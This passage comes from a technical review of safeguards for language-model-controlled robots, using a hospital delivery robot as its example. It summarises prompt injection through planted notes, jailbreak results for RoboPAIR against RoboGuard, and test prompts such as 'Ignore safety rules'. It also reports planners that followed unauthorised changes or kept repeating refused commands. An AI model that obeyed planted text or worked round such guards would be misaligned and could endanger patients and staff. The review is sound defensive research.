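Qwen's low starting rate is less reassuring than it appears, because its written reasoning usually didn't mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that a more conspicuous note might work better on Qwen. In 99.9% of successful attacks across the three models, the reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had generally read it and treated it as an order.

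None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task when the note was harmless. But sorting fruit doesn't require reading, and the team cautions that the defences could interfere with jobs that do, such as checking medication labels. The hospital robot could scan medicines with a separate barcode reader and pass only the product code to the planner. It could then cover the remaining text without losing the information it needs.

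### Which sources may give orders

Filters check whether a text is malicious, but Liu and colleagues argue in their survey of embodied agents that it matters more whether the text's source has the authority to change what the robot does. For example, a sign with an arrow to the left may be genuine but lack the authority to redirect a delivery.

Chepuri and Srivastava label each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the model itself. In their example, the robot sees a notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be malicious, out of date or true, but the system doesn't have to determine which, because text from the camera can never change the destination in the signed mission. The robot can stop and ask, or an operator can sign a new mission.

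To test this, the researchers planted unauthorised changes in the material given to two planners. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of 120 trials and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The authorisation check compared each resulting action with the signed mission and rejected all 109. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions, but that is too few to estimate how often it would wrongly reject one. The tests used symbolic actions, with no robot or simulator.

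The check relies on a correct mission and accurate information about the robot's position. In an early run, the researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the check allowed the robot to return without a low battery. If the robot's location system confuses two rooms, the check may approve a delivery to the wrong one. It will also approve a delivery to the wrong ward if an operator signed for that ward by mistake.

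Even so, separating sources seems a better foundation for the hospital robot than a filter, since only a few known people and systems need to give it orders. A filter can still help by catching planted text before the planner spends time on it.

### Harmless words, dangerous acts

A command can be dangerous even if it comes from an authorized nurse, is correctly formatted and contains no hostile language. Feng and colleagues point out that text filters don't check whether the resulting action respects the robot's physical limits or its surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but could be catastrophic near a person or the edge of a drop. A filter that checks only the text will treat the command the same way in both cases.

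Input checks can also miss the danger when a nurse asks a hospital robot to back up a little while a patient's drip line hangs behind it. The nurse is authorized to ask, and the wording is harmless. Catching the danger requires the drip line's position and the robot's next movement, so the checks on the robot's plan and motion have to do it.

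## Checking the AI's plan before the robot starts it

An interceptor that checks the planner's whole list of steps can catch mistakes that don't show up in any single step. For example, driving along a corridor and releasing a tray are each harmless, but releasing the tray in the corridor is not. The interceptor therefore needs machine-checkable rules about the order of steps.

### Rules about order and time

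Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such rules. It treats a run of the robot as a sequence of moments and specifies which facts must hold at which moments. It uses the ordinary logical operators "not" (!), "and" (&) and "implies" (→) and adds operators for time. G p means that p holds at every moment from now on. F p means that p holds now or at some later moment. p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds now or at some later moment and p holds at every moment from now until then.

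Two rules for the hospital robot would look like this:

G !in(operating_area)

!release(tray) U held(tray)

The robot never enters the operating area, and it doesn't release the tray until a person holds it. The second formula is stricter than its English version because it also requires that somebody eventually takes the tray, so a robot that waits all night at an empty desk violates the formula. A weaker version of "until", written W, drops that requirement.

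The formula also stops restricting releases once a person has held the first tray, so the robot could then drop a second tray on the floor. For a round with several trays, the engineer should write G (release(tray) → held(tray)), which applies to every release.

To check a plan, a program converts each formula into a small state machine, called an automaton, and feeds it the plan one step at a time. The automaton for the tray rule starts in a "not yet held" state, where any release means rejection. Suppose the planner proposes this:

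1. Collect the tray from the kitchen.
2. Take the lift up one floor.
3. Drive through the operating area.
4. Drive to the ward 4 desk.
5. Release the tray.

Step 3 breaks the first rule, so the interceptor rejects the plan while the robot is still in the kitchen. The interceptor also reports the step and the rule it broke, because without that information the planner might well propose the same route again. The planner replaces step 3 with a drive along the east corridor. The revised plan fails at step 5, because no earlier step puts the tray in anyone's hands. The planner inserts "wait until a person takes hold of the tray", and both automata accept the new plan.

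That approval is valid only if every step turns out as described. The nurse may never come to the desk, so the interceptor has to keep its automata running during the delivery and check a sensor on the tray at the moment of release. The map also has to be right. If it shows the operating area ten metres from where it really is, the robot can satisfy the formula and still drive into that area.

### Translating English rules into formulas

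Few hospital managers can write LTL. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate English rules into LTL formulas and asked experts to check the translations. An automaton tracked the robot's actions, blocked any that broke a rule and sent the planner an explanation, much as in the tray example.

The team tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with GPT-4 as the planner and up to five rules at a time. With expert-checked formulas, no run broke a rule and the planner completed 98% of tasks. Without the expert check, 84% of runs broke no rules when the rules concerned the order of visiting rooms, and 94% when they also covered handling objects. The planner also completed fewer tasks, because a mistranslated rule can block a correct action. When the team put the rules in the planner's prompt instead, only 54% to 62% of runs broke no rules.

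The prompt-only method got worse as rules were added. On a real Spot robot, it followed all the rules in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. The Safety Chip followed all the rules in every run, with up to ten rules. But the trial had only two tasks, and Yang and colleagues assumed the formulas were correct and gave the software access to the state of each object. This result therefore measures how well the automaton enforces correct rules when it has correct facts. A hospital robot would have to get those facts from its own sensors.

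### RoboGuard: general rules, applied to the present scene

An expert needs to check a rule like "never enter the operating area" only once. "Avoid hazardous areas" is harder to check in advance, because the hazard may be a spill by the lift today and a ladder on the ward tomorrow. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a system that writes new formulas while the robot works.

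Before deployment, the designer gives RoboGuard general rules and a description of the commands the robot accepts. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves, its mapping software builds a graph of places and objects, whose links show which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place.

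A protected language model, which the team calls the "root of trust", receives the rules, the commands and the graph. It reasons in writing about each rule, then outputs formulas about commands and places in the graph. If the hospital robot's map showed a spill beside the lift, the model might write G !goto(lift_lobby). The model never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't try to manipulate it.

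The next stage uses no language model. A program joins the formulas with "and", builds an automaton from them and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot gets it unchanged. Otherwise, the program returns the safety formula instead of the plan.

The algorithm Ravichandran and colleagues print keeps either the whole plan or none of it, although they describe this stage as following the plan as closely as safety allows. A robot can satisfy "never go to the lift lobby" by standing still, so someone still has to produce a new plan that delivers the tray. They also prove that the output always satisfies the safety formula, but this proof can't show that the formula captures what the designer meant by "hazardous".

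### How RoboGuard held up under attack

The experiments focused on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The planner ran on GPT-4o and controlled a wheeled robot. Each attack had 210 trials, covering seven harmful behaviours with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. The behaviours included blocking an emergency exit, driving into a person and secretly watching someone.

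The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses another language model to refine the prompt over several rounds. In its adaptive versions, the attacker could also observe RoboGuard at work. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
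| RoboPAIR, attacker sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker also sees the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees map and formulas | – | 5.2% |

The main result, a fall from 92.3% to 2.3%, applies only to an attacker who prepared without access to the guard. A hospital should plan around the 5.2% figure, because a determined attacker may learn how the guard responds.

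On a real robot, all 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. One attack was meant to make the planner find a person and drive the robot into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. A single check at the start would therefore have approved the plan, but when the robot found someone, RoboGuard generated a formula for the new situation and blocked the approach.

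The robot completed every safe task with RoboGuard on, both in simulation and in the real world. This is encouraging, but the tasks were mostly errands such as finding a seat or counting chairs, and few came close to breaking a rule. A delivery robot that passes within a metre or two of patients all day would be a harder test for false stops.

Each check took one model query and about 4,330 tokens, compared with 15 queries and roughly 20,000 to 53,000 tokens for an adaptive attack. Ravichandran and colleagues don't report how long a check takes in seconds. If a query takes one to three seconds, the delay is acceptable before the hospital robot sets off, but at full speed the robot would travel up to three metres while waiting for the result.

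The attacks that got through succeeded because the language model had left out a formula or written a wrong one. Rules involving time led to these errors, as did objects with two uses, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon. When the team removed the written reasoning, RoboPAIR's success rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made the model's output more random, it rose to 25.7%.

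### The medicine in the box

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of harm hidden in a plan for serving coffee, in which the final step is to throw away a box with someone's medicine inside. That step looks harmless on its own, so a checker can find the harm only by tracking where the earlier steps left the medicine.

An LTL rule could catch this if someone had written one against discarding any container with medicine in it, and if the software tracked what was in the box. PROTEA is meant for harms that nobody listed in advance. It first filters out objects irrelevant to the plan. A language model then judges each action, given the current state of the remaining objects and the steps so far. If it finds the action harmless, another model call predicts the effect and updates the stored state, so the state already includes "the medicine is in the box" when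 the model judges the step that puts the box in the bin.

That makes two model calls per step. A 12-step plan could need 24 calls, which would take 24 to 72 seconds at one to three seconds per call.

The team tested PROTEA by inserting 91 handmade harmful sequences into 750 harmless household plans from a simulator. In the easy cases the harmful steps came one after another, and in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separated them. Six language models judged the plans, both with PROTEA and with a simpler method that showed them the whole plan at once.

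The simpler method flagged few harmless plans, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4 missed between 21% and 49% of the malicious ones. PROTEA substantially improved the results for these three judges, even on the hard cases, but worsened them for the other three. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

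| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

Judging one action at a time led these models to flag many harmless actions, such as a robot walking towards a bin, throwing away clean towels or switching on one light after switching off another. With Grok-3-mini, nearly a third of the flagged plans were harmless. The proportion would be higher in a hospital, where almost every plan is harmless.

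All six judges are old by late-2026 standards, and a current model may be able to follow a long plan with fewer alarms. The medicine box belongs to the category that was hardest for the tested judges, the loss of important possessions such as keys, wallets and phones.

### Checks written as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that also keeps track of earlier steps but writes its checks as short code. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the objects in view, retrieves the three most relevant past cases and writes conditions for a Python interpreter to evaluate. One condition might stop a robot from switching on a microwave that has a fork inside.

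The model also reads the user's instruction at the start and derives rules about order and time, for example that the robot must turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. When the robot is about to break such a rule, the guard inserts the missing action and lets the plan continue.

The test used three planners built on GPT-4o in a simulated household. Without a guard, they carried out 84.1% of dangerous instructions on average. RoboSafe reduced this to 4.8%, while success on safe tasks dropped from 96.2% to 89.0%. With ThinkSafe, an earlier guard, the planners carried out 7.6% of dangerous instructions, but it blocked so much that only 24.1% of safe tasks succeeded. A hospital comparing products should insist on seeing both the rate of dangerous instructions carried out and the success rate on safe tasks.

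Results were much worse on long tasks, where safety depended on the order of many steps. RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10.0% to 36.7%, so most of these tasks still failed. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped both dangerous actions, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

The time reported for RoboSafe's checks probably leaves out the time the model needs to write them. An action took 0.15 s to check and execute with RoboSafe and 0.13 s to execute without a guard. A call to a cloud vision-language model usually takes much longer than the 0.02 s difference.

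### Does the judge share the planner's weaknesses?

RoboGuard used GPT-4o for both the judge and the planner it checks, so the judge may miss the same hazards as the planner, as Kim and colleagues warn.

Jailbreaks mostly work by getting a model to comply with requests it can recognise as harmful. The unguarded planner could recognise the harm, since it refused nearly every plain request. The protected model never saw the attacker's words. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the protected model, so the fall from 92.3% to 2.3% must come from the way RoboGuard arranges the check rather than from a smarter judge. The experiments don't show how much of the fall comes from isolation alone, because no variant let the protected model read the attack.

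Other designs also keep the safety check separate from the planner. SAFER, by Huang and colleagues, runs a safety model in parallel with the planner and outside the planner's context. RoboSafe is less isolated because its guard reads the user's instruction. Jailbreaks succeeded against RoboSafe only 5.2% of the time, but they were written to get past the planner's safeguards, not the guard's. RoboSafe also saves new cases for later use if their code runs without errors, but error-free code can still express a bad judgement, which the guard might then retrieve as an example.

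Isolation also doesn't protect against false information from the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard's map comes from the robot's own sensors, so an attacker who can corrupt the map can influence the formulas without writing to the model. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. Formal checking can't fix this, since it only compares the plan with the formulas it receives.

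For the hospital robot, isolation answers the part of the objection about persuasion, but not the part about blind spots. People should write and verify the rules they can state in advance, such as those for the operating area and the tray, and use a language-model judge to add restrictions for hazards they didn't foresee. Some newer checkers also use logic. Liu and colleagues' survey of embodied agents lists SafeGate, which uses an automated logic solver and has been tested on a real robot, and LogicGuard, which pairs the planner with a critic based on temporal logic but has been tested only in simulation.

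### Shields built from the rules

A checker can also replace an unsafe command with a safe one instead of only rejecting it. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) generates a program that does this, called a shield, directly from LTL formulas. The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment may choose any terrain, slope or obstacle distance the rules allow, and the shield must always have a response that keeps the formulas true. If a winning strategy exists, the software computes it in advance and stores it as a table. At run time the shield mostly looks up its response in the table, which took about 0.1 ms per control step.

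The shield was tested on four simulated four-legged robots with rules such as "never gallop on a steep slope". Each robot went through 120 scenarios of 20 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated instructions into commands and, in some runs, also chose the instructions. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human instructions and 560 times under the model's own, but with it they never did. When another copy of the model explained each correction to the planner, unsafe proposals became less common but didn't stop.

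The shield also slowed the robots. In a separate test with odd or vague instructions, such as "Show us how nervous you are", it intervened in about 7% of steps and average speed fell by roughly a third.

The mathematics predicts zero violations if the formulas are right and the environment stays within the assumed limits. A simulator can guarantee those limits. The slope in these tests never changed by more than two units per step, but a real robot may meet a kerb. Rodríguez and Sánchez call the work a first step and list sensor noise and contact with the ground among the problems still to solve on hardware. Their shield also acts on speed and gait, so it is closer to the motors than a check on the hospital robot's route would be.

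### What an interceptor can enforce in principle

Some rules are impossible for any interceptor to enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that, like Anderson's reference monitor, watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens".

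A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is some step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by anything at all, also break it. This definition doesn't depend on whether breaking the rule is dangerous. "Never enter the operating area" is a safety property because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the entry.

A monitor that can only halt the robot can't enforce "The tray eventually reaches ward 4". However late the robot is, it could still arrive, so halting is never justified and would guarantee failure. The tray rule with U combines both kinds of requirement, since it forbids an early release and also requires that someone takes the tray. The monitor can enforce the version with W, which only forbids the early release.

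A monitor can't enforce every safety property. The rule "deliver within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about programs that must not wait longer than a set time for a resource. The same reasoning applies to people's actions, since halting the robot doesn't prevent a visitor from walking into it.

When several monitors that can only halt the robot run together, the robot has to obey all their rules, so formulas from a language model can't loosen the rules a person has verified. But those formulas can tighten the limits until the robot does nothing, which satisfies every safety property that allows it to stand still.

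Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also insert actions or hold them back. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obeyed, so a false stop violates transparency. They proved that, under these conditions, these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and also some rules that a monitor that can only halt a run can't.

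Suppose the hospital robot has a medicine drawer that it must lock again after every unlocking. Unlocking the drawer breaks the rule until the robot locks it again. A monitor that can only halt the robot must either forbid the unlocking, which leaves the nurse without medicine, or allow it and risk the robot stopping with the drawer open. An editing monitor can insert the lock command before the robot drives away.

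The general method of Ligatti and colleagues is less practical here because it holds actions back until they form a valid sequence, then releases them together. That works for database entries, but on the robot the drawer would unlock and lock again before the nurse could reach in. Inserting the lock command avoids this problem, but if the planner crashes while the drawer is open, no further action triggers the monitor to insert it.

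## Limiting each motion command before it reaches the motors

Even when a delivery plan has been approved, the hospital robot could drive too fast past a particular patient. Its motion controller sends fifty speed commands a second, and any of them could be unsafe for whatever is in the corridor at that moment. An interceptor has only a few milliseconds to check each command, far too little time to run a language model, so it uses arithmetic instead.

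### Permitted interfaces and fixed limits

An allowlist names the commands a robot will accept, and the interceptor refuses all others. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas and colleagues used a program called the validator to check each of the model's requests against an allowlist before the robot could act on it. On the wheeled robot, the validator let the model read the sensors, publish speeds to one topic and send destinations to the navigation software. It refused everything else, including any change to a parameter.

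The validator also rejected any direct command to move faster than 1.0 m/s or turn faster than 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second. It returned the reason to the model so the model could try a slower command. A separate emergency stop could halt the robot whatever the model was doing.

To test the limits, Cardenas and colleagues wrote ten adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules", and gave each one to four models ten times. The validator blocked at least one action on 9% of prompts with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the blocked actions reached the robot.

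That perfect record was easy to achieve, because comparing a number with 1.0 involves no hard cases, but it does show that the models found no way around the comparison in 400 attempts. Telling the model its limits helped a little. When the team removed the limits from GPT-5.2's instructions but kept enforcing them, the share of prompts with a blocked action rose from 9% to 12%.

Some models kept repeating a command that the validator had already refused. These loops accounted for 19% of failed tasks overall and 31% of Llama 4's. *ROSClaw* had no automatic way to break them, so the hospital robot should stop and call for help after a set number of retries.

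Even a speed check is easy to get wrong. Software represents results such as zero divided by zero as "not a number" (NaN), and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than a number is false. A rule that rejects speeds above 1.0 would therefore let NaN through. The rule should instead accept a speed only if it lies between the minimum and maximum allowed speeds.

Reducing an excessive command can also change the robot's path. Suppose the controller commands 1.4 m/s while turning at 0.7 rad/s, which gives a curve with a radius of 2 m. If the interceptor cuts only the speed to 1.0 m/s, the radius shrinks to about 1.4 m and the robot may clip the corner it is rounding. Reducing the turning rate to 0.5 rad/s as well keeps the robot on the original curve.

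None of this prevents collisions. A command to drive at 1.0 m/s is within the limits even with a wall half a metre ahead. Cardenas and colleagues say that their validator enforced speed bounds and that collision avoidance needs further layers. They offer an optional guard that blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m. That would be too late for the hospital robot, which needs 0.45 m to stop from full speed.

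### The distance needed to stop

A better limit depends on how much room the robot has. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the usual formula:

required distance = v × τ + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed, τ the time before the brakes act, a the braking deceleration and m the margin to leave at the end. For the hospital robot at 1.0 m/s, this comes to 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.75 m.

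The interceptor can also work backwards from the distance it has. With 0.6 m clear ahead, the permitted speed satisfies

0.2v + v²/4 + 0.3 = 0.6

and the solution is about 0.77 m/s. The software should round down, since 0.77 exactly would take the robot a couple of millimetres into its margin. The same calculation gives a limit for every distance:

| Clear distance ahead | Highest permitted speed |
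|---|---|
| 0.75 m or more | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.58 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.35 m/s |
| 0.3 m or less | 0 m/s |

These limits assume that the obstacle is standing still. From full speed the robot takes 0.7 s to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.0 m/s covers another 0.7 m. To keep its margin, the robot would have to start braking when the person is 1.45 m away. People will walk towards the robot in any hospital, so hospitals should use this larger distance or have the robot drive more slowly.

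The measured distance is also uncertain, so one recommendation is to subtract the possible error before making the comparison. If the sensor's standard deviation is 0.06 m and the designer subtracts two standard deviations, a reading of 0.6 m counts as 0.48 m and the permitted speed drops from 0.77 to about 0.54 m/s. A more accurate sensor would therefore let the robot drive faster with the same protection.

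### Control barrier functions

The stopping-distance check suits a robot driving straight at something. A robot that can also steer, or an arm that can move in six directions, may have several safe options, and slowing down may not be the best one. A control barrier function lets the interceptor pick the safe command closest to the one the AI requested.

The designer first defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The interceptor then permits only commands that satisfy

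rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number the designer chooses. When h is large, it may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so a robot that starts out safe can never cross the edge. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the interceptor chooses the one with the smallest squared difference from the request. If the request already satisfies it, the interceptor changes nothing.

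Suppose the hospital robot is heading for a wall at distance d and must stay 0.3 m away. The designer sets h = d − 0.3. Driving forward at speed v makes h fall at the rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.3)

With α set to 2 per second and the wall 0.6 m away, the limit is 0.6 m/s. The interceptor would reduce a request for 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leave a request for 0.4 m/s unchanged. At 0.4 m from the wall, the limit is 0.2 m/s. In theory, the robot slows smoothly and never reaches the 0.3 m line.

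The proof assumes that the robot reaches each new speed instantly, so a robot that responds more slowly can still crash. With α set to 10, the formula allows full speed until the wall is 0.4 m away. The robot then travels 0.2 m before its brakes act, which leaves 0.2 m of the 0.25 m it needs to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, even though every command the interceptor approved satisfied the condition.

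The repair is to include braking in h itself:

h = d − 0.3 − 0.2v − v²/4

This h is the distance left after subtracting the room the robot needs to stop. The interceptor now has to limit acceleration as well as speed. Once the brakes act, each centimetre the robot travels also shortens its remaining braking distance by a centimetre, so braking fully always satisfies the condition. With the simpler h, the interceptor could reach a point where it permitted only commands that the brakes couldn't carry out.

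Finding a valid h is much harder for a machine with many joints and limited motors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open problem. It also points out that small changes near the edge of the safe region can switch the correction on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Because the condition applies only to the present moment, enforcing it can leave a robot in a position where no permitted command remains.

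### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture switches between controllers instead of correcting commands. It lets a capable controller that nobody can fully verify drive the robot, and hands control to a simple, verified one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers originally wanted it to try out new controllers on dangerous machines. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle, in which its complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where an older, simpler one could still stabilise it.

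The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers fundamental to the design. The hospital robot's fallback only has to brake in a straight line, which an engineer can verify. It doesn't need to recognize a ward.

Deciding when to switch is hard because the simple controller can't prevent an accident if it takes over too late, but switching too early interrupts the capable controller unnecessarily. The designer therefore works out every state from which the simple controller can still recover. For the braking fallback, these are the combinations of speed and distance that pass the stopping-distance check. A third component, the decision module, predicts the state the robot will reach after the next command and allows the command only if that state is recoverable.

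The prediction has to extend at least to the next distance reading. At full speed, the decision module can switch as late as 0.75 m and still keep the margin, but the robot moves 10 cm between readings. If the robot is 0.80 m away at one reading, it will be 0.70 m away at the next, which is too late. The module should therefore switch at 0.85 m.

Jäger and colleagues applied this to a wheeled parcel-delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. It had to stay within 1 m of its planned path so that it wouldn't leave the pavement. The capable controller was a neural network trained by imitation. The fallbacks were two versions of a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path.

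Before the robot ran, software calculated the positions and headings from which each fallback would return it to the path without letting it stray more than 1 m. These depend on how sharply the path bends, so the team stored a separate set for each range of curvature. While the robot drove, the decision module looked up only the sets that matched the path ahead. A single set covering every bend would have been much smaller and would have forced the robot to switch more often.

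The neural network regained control only once the robot was well inside a central region where recovery was certain. This gap between the two switching points keeps control from passing rapidly back and forth. The hospital robot could likewise wait until the metre ahead of it is clear before letting the navigation software drive again.

The decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which would fit within the hospital robot's 20 ms control cycle. The team reports that the robot stayed within its limits when they injected faults. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. With more realistic physics, the team had to determine how much further ahead the module needed to predict.

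The set of recoverable states is valid only while the robot behaves as the designer assumed. If a wet floor halves the hospital robot's braking to 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.7 m before it stops. If it began braking 0.75 m from a patient, it would stop 5 cm away. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that can trigger the switch when the machine stops behaving as expected, even if its state still looks recoverable.

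For the hospital robot, a stopping-distance check that falls back to braking seems better. The check is small enough to run on the safety controller, and standing still in a corridor is usually harmless. A barrier function would make driving smoother, so it could run on the main computer as an extra layer. Robot arms need barrier functions more, because an arm often has to move around an object to finish its task.

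### Filters on vision-language-action models

With a vision-language-action model, the motion command may be the only thing a filter can check. Most published tests of these filters use tabletop robot arms.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to the model π0.5 without retraining it. Before each task, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and depth measurements locate it. AEGIS encloses the object and the robot's gripper each in an imaginary ellipsoid and uses the gap between the ellipsoids as h. The vision-language model is too slow to run again during the task, so the obstacle's ellipsoid stays where it was at the start.

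In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path, AEGIS cut the share of runs with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%. Task success also rose, because the unfiltered model often knocked over an obstacle that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

The stored ellipsoid gives little protection if the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this type on obstacles that moved during the task. The filter received the obstacle's exact position, but only once, at the start. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 70.8% with the filter and 76.3% without one.

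The paper's own filter, KNOWS, tracks every object at each step. To avoid treating the target as an obstacle, it reads the model's internal attention, which shows what the arm is reaching for. KNOWS reduced collisions with moving obstacles to 26.9%. When the obstacles stayed still, though, the simpler filter had fewer collisions in seven of eight comparisons, partly because it was given the obstacle's exact position.

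AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the table. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm and followed the hazard with an image-tracking method that needs little compute. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard, this filter had a collision rate of 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS.

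| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 0.36 ms, filter only |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 49.3 ms, with tracking |
| Agarwal, mostly moving hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% | 2.2 ms, filter only |

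The filters can't be ranked from these rows because the tests differed. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre. The robot itself touched the hazard in 53.9% of runs without the filter and 13.2% with it. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it.

The times are also hard to compare because 99% of steps stayed within 2.2 ms, while 49.3 ms is an average. The system with that average has 50 ms per step, so some steps may well have run over. The hospital robot has 20 ms per command, which is enough for the barrier calculation but not for tracking objects this way at every step.

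Even the best of these filters failed to prevent a collision in about a quarter of runs, which would be unacceptable around patients. The arms worked in deliberately cluttered scenes, so a robot in an open corridor should do better. But the results show that a filter can fall far short of its mathematical guarantee in use.

### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, such as picking the wrong object or underestimating its size. Unprotected parts of the arm may also hit things, they note. In one of Agarwal's test conditions, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 runs, and the filter protected a different object.

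*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also compared filters given the true positions of obstacles with filters that used camera images. Those given true positions completed more tasks and had similar or lower collision rates. Two tasks still had high collision rates when the filter relied on images.

Perception explains only part of the collision rate, however. When Agarwal gave the filter the exact shape and movement of a hazard that slid 300 mm away, the rate fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%. Even with this information, the filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it could only approximate how the arm's joints would carry out a command.

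The filters also differ in what they do when no safe command exists. KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter fails open, carrying out the model's original command and logging that it did so. This may be tolerable in an experiment with a plastic bottle, but on the hospital robot it would remove the protection when the danger is greatest.

As Or points out, a barrier function can't verify that its inputs are true. The hospital robot's stopping-distance check has the same weakness. If its laser scanner sits 20 cm above the floor, the beam may pass under an overbed table, and the corridor will appear clear. The sensor checks described earlier wouldn't catch this, because every reading would be correct at the scanner's height. The robot needs a second sensor that covers the heights the scanner misses.

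### Safe but stuck

A filter that prevents every collision can still keep the robot from finishing its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) tested this on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. The arm collided in every run without a filter and in none with one, but with the filter the π0.5 model completed only 5% of its runs on either task. GR00T N1.5 completed 40%.

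The filter had pushed the arm into positions that never appeared in the training examples, and the model had not learned how to continue from there. Training the models on the same number of examples, but with more varied routes to the goal, raised success to between 65% and 75%. When the examples also showed people steering around obstacles in several ways, success rose to between 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the percentages are rough, but the improvement is large.

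After training on the varied examples, π0.5 still needed the filter. Without it, the model collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% to 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones. Training and filtering seem to address different parts of the problem, which weakens the case for using only one.

Overall success rates can hide runs in which the arm avoids the hazard but fails the task. In Agarwal's tests with still hazards, guarding the whole forearm left overall task success about the same as with no filter, but the share of these runs rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. A buyer should therefore ask how many tasks finish without a collision and how many end with the robot safe but stuck.

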